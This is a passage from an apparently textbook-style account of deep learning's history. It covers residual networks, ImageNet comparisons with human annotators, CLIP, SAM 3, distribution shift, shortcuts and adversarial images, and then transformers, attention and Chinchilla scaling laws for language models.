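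Deeper networks could still perform worse than shallower ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two plain networks on the contest data. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9% and the 34-layer network 28.5%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training pictures, so memorisation could not explain the difference. In principle, it could do at least as well as the smaller network by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find that solution or anything as good.

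The remedy was to make passing the input on unchanged the easy option. A residual connection carries the input x of a few layers around them and adds it to their output F(x):

output = x + F(x)

Suppose a group of layers receives the number 5 and the best output would be 5.2. An ordinary group has to produce the full 5.2, while a residual group only has to produce a correction of 0.2. If the best output is 5, the residual group's weights can shrink to zero.

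With this addition, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer network of the same type, and neither had more weights than its plain counterpart. Why it works is less clear. Many explanations emphasise that the slope of x + F(x) is 1 plus the slope of F(x), so the error signal always has a direct way back to the early layers. But vanishing gradients are unlikely to fully explain the results, because He and colleagues had checked the slopes in their plain networks and found them healthy. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly.

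A residual network with 152 layers needed less computation than a 19-layer network from the year before. Six residual networks together won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. On a smaller set of pictures, though, a network with 1,202 layers learned its training examples almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than a network with 110 layers.

The table shows the winning entries that used only the contest's own training images. The 2017 result, the last before the organisers retired the classification contest, comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

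| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network, 8 layers | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | Residual networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6 |
| 2017 | SENet | Modified residual network | 2.3 |

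### The human error rate

Writers who say that computers overtook people at recognising images usually compare these figures with a human top-5 error of about 5%, a number that comes chiefly from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 class names, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong.

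The task is strange for a human. Labelling an image took about a minute, and much longer for some dogs, birds and monkeys. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the contest paper and competed against a network, writes that people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet and that it took "a lot of learning about dog breeds".

About two-thirds of the first annotator's errors came from unfamiliarity with the classes. In 37% of all errors, the annotator confused similar classes, such as breeds of dog. In another 24%, the annotator had not considered the right class, and in 5% the 13 examples showed too little of the variety within a class. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, and the annotator made no errors of that type. The network also had trouble with photographs altered by colour filters,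 and with drawings, statues and plush toys.

The human annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone gives it a margin of about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with being the first to beat that rate, but He and colleagues list two earlier systems with error rates of 4.94% and 4.82%. Both rates are within the margin, so they don't show that either system was more accurate than the annotator. ResNet's 3.57% is outside the margin, so it was more accurate than this annotator on this test.

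That is an achievement, but the test measured knowledge of its categories as well as the ability to see. An expert on dogs would have avoided many of the human errors. Russakovsky and colleagues also took 204 images that both annotators had labelled and counted an image as correct if either person got it right. The error fell to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. This comparison favours the humans, who had up to ten guesses between them, but it shows that they often failed on different pictures and that a better-prepared person could have scored well below 5.1%.

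A network may also name an object correctly by relying on its background. A separate task in the contest required systems to name the object and draw a box around it. Based on the best entry for each class, very large things such as mosques and steel arch bridges were among the easiest to name, at 96.4% accuracy, but the hardest to locate, at 73.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that such objects tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help a system name them. Networks trained on ImageNet also lost accuracy on newly collected photographs, for reasons that the next section examines.

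### Captions in place of fixed labels

A network trained for the contest can give only 1,000 answers. To add another, such as "electric scooter", its developers have to collect labelled pictures and train it again. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which removed this limit by learning from hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them.

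CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives a score for how well the picture and the text match. Training takes a large batch of pictures with their captions, scores every picture against every caption, and raises the scores of the true pairs relative to the rest. This method is called contrastive training. For one picture:

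p(own caption) = exp(score with own caption) / sum of exp(score) over all captions in the batch

Here exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Suppose a batch has three captions, and a photograph of a dog on a beach scores 3 with its own caption, 1 with "a cat on a sofa" and 0 with "a red bus". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of the right caption is 20.1 / 23.8, or 84%. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to raise this probability. The same calculation is also done for each caption, using its scores with the pictures in the batch.

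To classify an image, a user writes the possible answers as text, such as "a photo of a husky" and "a photo of a wolf", and takes the one with the highest score. The user can change the list of classes just by editing the text. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a 50-layer residual network without training on any of the contest's labelled images. But the networks can match most pairs correctly while learning little about how objects relate, because a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in who is chasing whom.

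CLIP can score how well a text matches a picture, but it cannot write text. To let a language model answer questions about a picture, developers typically connect it to an image network, often one trained in the way CLIP was. The image network cuts the picture into small squares, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares of 16 by 16. It turns each square into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model receives them as extra tokens before the question, and it learns to use them by training on pictures with questions and answers. Google trained its Gemini models on text and pictures together from the start.

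### Recognition and segmentation in 2026

Early comparisons often found these general models worse at naming objects than networks trained on ImageNet's labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that gap to the test. They relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes and allowed an image to have several correct names. The measured accuracy of the general models rose by up to 10.8%, much more than that of the networks trained on the original labels, probably because those networks had also learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including some of the mistakes. In a trial on difficult images, human annotators accepted or used the general models' suggestions about half the time.

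*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) breaks down the corrected results by type of picture. On stylised depictions, general models were only 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate than usual, while EfficientNetV2, trained on labels alone, lost 9.8 points. When the picture contained readable text, models trained with language gained 6 to 16 points and EfficientNetV2 lost 6.7. GoogLeNet also had trouble with drawings and printed words in 2014, so training on language has greatly reduced two old weaknesses. But images whose original label was wrong remain hard for every type of model, with accuracy between 29% and 46% even against the corrected labels. General models still make other errors of perception, which a later section covers.

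Many uses require more than naming what is in a picture. A robot picking up a cup must identify which pixels belong to the cup, a task called segmentation. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. The model processes a picture with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds on one high-end chip. In March 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs released version 3.1, which runs faster because it follows several objects through a video together.

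To train it, the developers collected outlines for 4 million different phrases. ImageNet had relied on human votes, but Meta trained language models on people's decisions to accept or reject an outline, then had the models do much of the checking. This doubled the speed of the work, and people concentrated on the pictures where the system failed. The developers also added many phrases for things absent from the picture but easy to confuse with something in it. In one experiment, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the overall score from 28.3 to 43.0. The outlines hardly improved, and nearly all of the gain came from judging correctly whether the object was there.

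The overall score combines that judgement with the quality of the outlines, and the maximum is 100. On Meta's main test, SAM 3 scored 54.1, the best earlier system 24.6, and Gemini 2.5, a general model of the same year, 13.0. People scored 72.8 because they disagree about, for example, what counts as a "cozy" chair and whether a mirror includes its frame. SAM 3 therefore reached about three-quarters of the human score on a test with 207,000 different phrases, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

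SAM 3 handles only simple phrases, but a language model can use it as a tool for more complicated requests. The language model turns the request into short phrases, checks the outlines SAM 3 returns and tries again if they are wrong. On a test of requests that need reasoning, SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.0, compared with 65.0 for the best previous system. Neither model was trained on that kind of task.

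Some visual tasks remain difficult for SAM 3 without further training. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (November 2026) reports that the unmodified model scored about 0.5 out of 1 on camouflaged objects, and about 0.9 after additional training on such tasks. On two standard tests of marking edges, the unmodified model scored almost zero, 0.035 and 0.013. Overriding its estimate of whether the picture contained any edges raised the scores to 0.340 and 0.532 without new training. The model could already locate many of the edges, but this estimate had suppressed them.

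## Why accurate recognition was not general intelligence

By 2017, machines had roughly matched people on the Switchboard telephone calls and on ImageNet. It was tempting to reason from there as follows:

1. Machines match people at seeing and hearing.
2. Seeing and hearing are large parts of intelligence.
3. So machines with general intelligence are near.

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (November 2018), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell predicted that the latest forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fail like earlier ones, because machines did not understand the situations they dealt with. Her phone had transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". The two sentences sound nearly identical, and a listener picks the right one by knowing what hats are for.

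### The same objects in new photographs

Whether speech recognition matched human accuracy depended on the recordings, since IBM's tests found that people did much better on calls between relatives. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether accuracy on images also depended on the test pictures. They built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure. They took pictures uploaded to the photo website Flickr in about the same years, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions, and tested existing networks on 10,000 of them.

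| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original test (%) | Top-1 accuracy, new test (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Across all the networks, the losses were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. Luck cannot explain this, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. Another suspect was the old test itself. For years, researchers had kept whatever changes raised their scores on the same pictures, so their networks might have come to fit those pictures in particular. In that case the newest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking barely changed. A straight line fits the results:

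new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the pictures in their new test were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the networks scored almost as well as on the old test.

ResNet's top-5 error was 1.5 points lower than the human annotator's, whereas a small difference in how workers selected pictures raised the best network's top-5 error by six points. People may also lose accuracy on harder pictures, but such a small lead is evidence only about the set of pictures used to measure it.

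The new pictures still came from the same website. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, is often much larger. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) created such a shift deliberately. Photographs posted online usually show a chair upright, in a room where chairs belong. Barbu and colleagues paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app on each person's phone randomly picked a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and showed an animated box so that the person could position the object to match. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

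For those 113 kinds, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152's first guess was right 29% of the time, while seven people in a preliminary test were right about 95% of the time. Most of the objects were in the centre of the picture with nothing in front of them, so hidden objects were not the main problem. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and camera angles. Extra training on 16 ObjectNet photographs of each object raised ResNet-152's accuracy only to 45%.

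*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) criticizes Barbu and colleagues for testing the networks on whole scenes, although their ImageNet training had used mainly pictures of single objects. The difficulty of finding the object in the picture may therefore account for part of the reported loss in accuracy, but it cannot easily explain the effect of rotation, because upright and upturned chairs both appeared in whole scenes.

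### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most chairs in the training pictures stand beside a table, the table helps a network label the chair. Training rewards any cue that lowers the error, whether or not the cue is part of the object.

Networks can also use texture as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture with the texture of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for three-tenths of a second before choosing one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. By the same measure, ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, matched the shape 22.1%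 of the time, and its top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant".

Classifying ImageNet pictures requires little knowledge of shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to hold the outline of most objects, reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified pictures by shape 81% of the time. It also reached 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. Both networks had the same design, so the bias toward texture came largely from the data.

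### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Training holds the picture fixed and changes the weights to lower the error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple formula for doing this:

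altered pixel = original pixel + ε × sign(slope of the error for that pixel)

The sign is +1 if brightening the pixel would raise the error and −1 if darkening it would. The number ε sets how much each pixel's brightness changes. In an example with GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet's label changed.

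Such small changes can fool a network because it adds up so many of them. Suppose a single unit is connected to all 150,528 values in a picture, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the unit's total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.03. A network can therefore recognize pictures with ordinary camera noise and still fail on an adversarial image.

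Goodfellow and colleagues partly remedied this by including adversarial images in the training. On handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Because somebody has to design them, adversarial images are weak evidence about how a network handles everyday photographs. They are much stronger evidence that networks and people rely on different information, since people barely notice the changes. Mitchell describes a study in which a cruder change, pasting a small elephant into the corner of a living-room picture, also made programs misclassify other objects in the room.

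### A correct label without understanding

A recogniser that had none of these faults and named everything correctly would still lack most of what people mean by intelligence. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, made this point with a photograph of Barack Obama. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, places the scene in a locker room at the University of Texas in 2010. One of Obama's staff is weighing himself while the president jokingly presses a toe on the scale.

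Correct labels for this picture would include "person", "mirror" and "scale". To get the joke, a viewer has to know that a scale measures the force on it and that pressing a toe on it adds to that force. They must also realise that the man has not noticed the toe and will think the reading is his own weight, and that people tend to care about their weight. Karpathy's list of the knowledge required starts with an earlier step, recognising that some of the people in the picture are only reflections.

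A network built for the ImageNet contest cannot use any of this knowledge. It computes 1,000 scores for each picture separately, so it cannot combine facts or follow a story. It cannot plan, because it has no way to represent an action and its likely result. It also needs new labelled examples to take on a second task, such as judging whether someone is in danger. In a 2017 New York Times essay that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the best image systems could tell dog breeds apart but could not work out "Who is chasing whom and why?"

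The contest tested only naming, which is a much smaller part of intelligence than everything people do when they see and hear. People who see a prank usually understand it too, so it is plausible that seeing and hearing are large parts of human intelligence. But even sight as good as a person's would be weak evidence of general intelligence, since hawks have sharper eyes than people and cannot pass exams, while people born blind can. Even if machines had mastered a large part of intelligence, that would not show that the rest would come quickly.

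### What broader training repaired

People take shortcuts too. A pupil may learn that "altogether" in a maths problem means "add" and get most of the homework right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points to related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. If so, taking a shortcut does not prove a lack of intelligence. But if people and machines take different shortcuts, they will fail in different situations, which undermines the claim that machines match people.

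Larger training sets later removed much of the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets, although people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The size of the training set mattered most, and standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a newer design trained on one million. Training on adversarial images made networks more vulnerable to ordinary changes, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

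Equal accuracy did not mean equal mistakes. Two systems that are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance, so Geirhos and colleagues measured how far agreement exceeded that level:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A person and a network agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76% of the pictures, their consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. People were much more consistent with one another than with the networks. The networks tended to make the same errors as one another, even when their training methods differed. Larger training sets often made their errors more like people's, but a substantial gap remained.

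Newer models have also become much better at the kind of understanding Karpathy's photograph requires. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 film stills that require reasoning about what people are doing. In one picture, a boy laughs and yelps as a nurse vaccinates him. The 2017 model wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A 2024 model described an injection and the boy's energetic reaction.

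Murlidaran and Eckstein collected 20 human descriptions of each picture and had other people vote for the best. They scored the models by how close in meaning their descriptions were to the winning one. On the film stills, the four older models scored below the worst-rated human descriptions, while the five newer ones, all language models that accept pictures, scored close to the best-rated. The newer models also did well on pictures that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the films. But a one-sentence description can leave out details that the model has misread, which makes this a fairly easy test.

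### How current models still differ from people

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared errors again in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using the human answers from the 2021 study but grouping the altered images by how difficult people had found them. Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, made humanlike errors most consistently. Convolutional networks came fairly close on mildly altered images, but their agreement with people approached zero on badly degraded ones. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The models tested were older and smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result may not hold for those.

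People and models also differ in which distortions they spot easily. In *DistortBench* (2026), people identified the smoothing left by noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, compared with an average of 26.2% for the models. People identified oversaturated colour only 25.0% of the time.

Recent commercial models still fail on some questions that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%, even though a model needed only one correct answer in three tries to get credit for a question. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already found easy, so these scores exaggerate how often the models fail on visual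 questions in general, but they are better evidence of which skills remain weak.

The gap was even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting separate regions across a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%. Both models now have successors. The exam has five problems per task, too few to rank skills precisely, but chance cannot explain such a large difference between the models and the people.

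*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition, and attributes 94% of them to misreading what a scene showed or implied. In still pictures, common causes were misjudging an object's orientation and assuming that objects that overlap in the picture are lined up in space. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so asking a second model is a poor way to catch errors.

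Models now pass demanding exams but still miscount objects that people count easily. Development did not follow the order assumed in the old inference, in which perception was nearly finished and general ability would come next.

### What carried over to language

Success at recognition was better evidence about the training method than about the recognisers. Deep networks, graphics processors and residual connections also work for text, and some of the learned features carried over. The older captioning models that Murlidaran and Eckstein tested used a residual network to extract features from a picture and a second network to turn them into a sentence.

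An observer in 2017 could have argued that because the same method had worked on both sound and pictures, it might also work on language. This argument does not depend on how much of intelligence consists of seeing and hearing, and later events supported it. But the recognisers had learned mostly from examples that people had labelled, and nobody could label everything a reader needs to know to understand a textbook.

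## The view that prediction at large scale is enough

Training a model to predict the next word needs no labels, because the text itself shows which word comes next. The language models in older speech recognisers learned this task. Researchers at OpenAI came to believe that this task alone, with a large enough network and enough text, would produce most of what Bill Gates found missing.

Gates doubted that prediction at large scale was enough. He told OpenAI's leaders that language models would hit a limit unless somebody added an explicit store of knowledge and "explicit forms of symbolic logic", meaning written rules for deriving one statement from another. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* quotes him telling Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had been "very skeptical". In the Forbes interview, he told Konrad that OpenAI's leaders had changed his mind by showing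 him abilities that appeared as the models grew. He had chosen the AP Biology exam as a test because he thought that passing it would take abstract representations of the subject, "more than just statistical things". The result surprised him all the more because he regarded language models as relatives of programs he had written as a beginner, which filled sentence patterns with random nouns and verbs and occasionally produced something half sensible. Gates is not a neutral judge, since Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, but the exam result contradicted his own prediction of failure.

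### Tokens and loss

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A common method starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A frequent word such as "the" becomes one token, while a rare surname takes several. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The network receives the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training text contains the token that actually came next, and the error, usually called the loss, depends only on the probability which that token received:

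loss = −ln(probability given to the right token)

Suppose the text reads "A plant cell placed in fresh water will swell". If the model gives "swell" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives "swell" only 0.05, the loss is 3.00. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, and equal probabilities for all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. During this stage, called pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the program picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

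The loss also measures compression. An efficient code uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones, with 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 4.3 bits at 0.05, so a model that predicts better can store the same text in a smaller file. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) defines pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text before any later training. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

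### Attention

Good prediction often depends on a word that came much earlier. Until about 2017, most language networks were recurrent, which means they processed tokens one after another and kept a running summary of fixed size. Details from early in a passage tended to fade from the summary, and training was slow because each step had to wait for the one before. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which replaces the running summary with an operation called attention.

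Take the sentence "The nurse fed the parrot because it was hungry". A model that has reached the pronoun will predict the rest better if it can connect "it" with "parrot". Each token is represented by a list of numbers, from which the network computes three more lists using weights set in training. The query describes what kind of earlier token would be relevant, the key describes the token so that queries can match it, and the value holds the information to pass on. Then:

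attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ means multiplying each query by each key, number by number, and adding up the products, as CLIP does to compare a picture with a caption. A high total means a good match. d is how many numbers each key contains, and dividing by its square root stops the totals from growing just because the keys are long. Softmax then turns the results into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponentials and division as CLIP's formula. The output is the weighted average of the values.

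Suppose that keys have four numbers, so √d is 2, and consider only three of the earlier words.

| Earlier word | Query of "it" × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| fed | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| parrot | 5 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.77 |

The list for "it" now receives 77% of its new information from "parrot", and later layers can use this to favour words that describe animals. The model learned this connection without a written rule that "it" seldom refers to a nurse. Connecting pronouns with the right nouns lowers the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys to strengthen those connections.

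A transformer does many such calculations in parallel, follows them with an ordinary layer, and repeats both steps dozens of times, with residual connections like those in ResNet. It also needs information about each token's position, because the formula ignores word order. In a language model, the calculation for each token uses only that token and earlier ones, because otherwise the input would include the answer the network is supposed to predict. This restriction allows the network to predict the next token at every position in a training passage at the same time, which suits graphics processors. However, every token has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so a passage of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens requires about two million.

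### Why prediction might require knowledge

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet before co-founding OpenAI, explained the central argument in 2023 with the example of a detective novel. Near the end, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. To give the right name a high probability, a model must have kept track of the characters, their motives and the clues.

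A model could also beat chance with a shortcut, such as learning that the first suspect is rarely guilty, and this would lower the loss somewhat. The argument therefore also assumes that shortcuts eventually stop helping, so that a model can lower the loss further only by following the clues. This is plausible, but gradient descent does not always find a solution that would lower the loss. For example, the 34-layer network could not learn to copy an 18-layer one. Researchers had to build language models to find out whether they would learn to follow the clues.

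Learning to reason also lowers the loss only slightly. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a chain of reasoning, and that a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.05 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 2.30 / 1,000, or 0.0023. Learning grammar and stock phrases lowers it much more, which probably explains why early language models wrote grammatical nonsense. It would also explain why a slight fall in an already low loss could bring a large gain in ability.

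Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on that last point in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), the boldest recent statement of the view. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw out abilities that come from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He supports this with OpenAI's internal loss measurements. The last column of the table below converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token.

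| Model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step working | 40 |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47 |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between models that could chat fluently and models that could produce new mathematics. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The figures come from predicting OpenAI's own computer code, so they provide little direct evidence about prose. The models in the table also differ in their training after pretraining.

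Supporters of scale often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps for a while, and then a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and more on computing power.

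Sutton recommends methods that keep improving as computing power grows, namely search and learning, rather than size for its own sake. He also wants AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A language model fits the first recommendation better than the second, because it learns from what people have already written. R&D World reports that Sutton has since sided with the critics of language models.

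### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, showed that a transformer's loss falls smoothly and predictably as its size, its training data and the computing power increase. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, and fitted their results to this formula:

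L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because text is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text, so about the same amount of computation could train a model with a quarter of Gopher's weights on over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model and named it Chinchilla.

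| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 280 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 1,400 |
| Loss from limited size, A/Nᵃ | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data, B/Dᵇ | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance a little, but the extra text helps more. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the training text.

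The practical rule is to use about 20 training tokens for each weight. By that standard, GPT-3 and Gopher were badly undertrained, with between one and two tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same survey attributes the earlier advice to favour bigger networks to measurements taken early in training. Many developers now go far beyond 20 so that they can use a smaller model, which costs less to run.

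The exact constants have proved less reliable than the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published formula did not fit it well. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the constants less accurate. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The new fit raised E from 1.69 to about 1.82, though it still supported roughly 20 tokens per weight. The usual procedure starts from 4,500 guesses and keeps whichever gives the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) warns that very different constants can describe the same runs about equally well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to developers holds despite such problems. But E is the least certain part of the formula in practice, and without it nobody can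 say how much room for improvement is left.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.34, a network ten times larger still has 46% of its former size-related loss. Altman summarizes this by saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which would mean that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence increases in equal steps on a single scale. The objection is sound, because the scaling laws describe loss and do not predict which exams a model will pass.

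### GPT-2, GPT-3 and preference training

OpenAI's GPT models are transformers pretrained to predict the next token. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on about eight million web pages. Earlier programs tended to become incoherent after a sentence or two. GPT-2 was, by OpenAI's own assessment, arguably the first to write coherent paragraphs consistently, though it was prone to repeating and contradicting itself in longer pieces.

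GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and much the same design as GPT-2. Its new ability was learning from examples in the text it was given, without any change to its weights. This let users set the form and tone of its writing by example. If a user typed three blunt sentences, each followed by a polite version, and then a fourth blunt sentence, GPT-3 would usually continue with a polite version of the fourth. When OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

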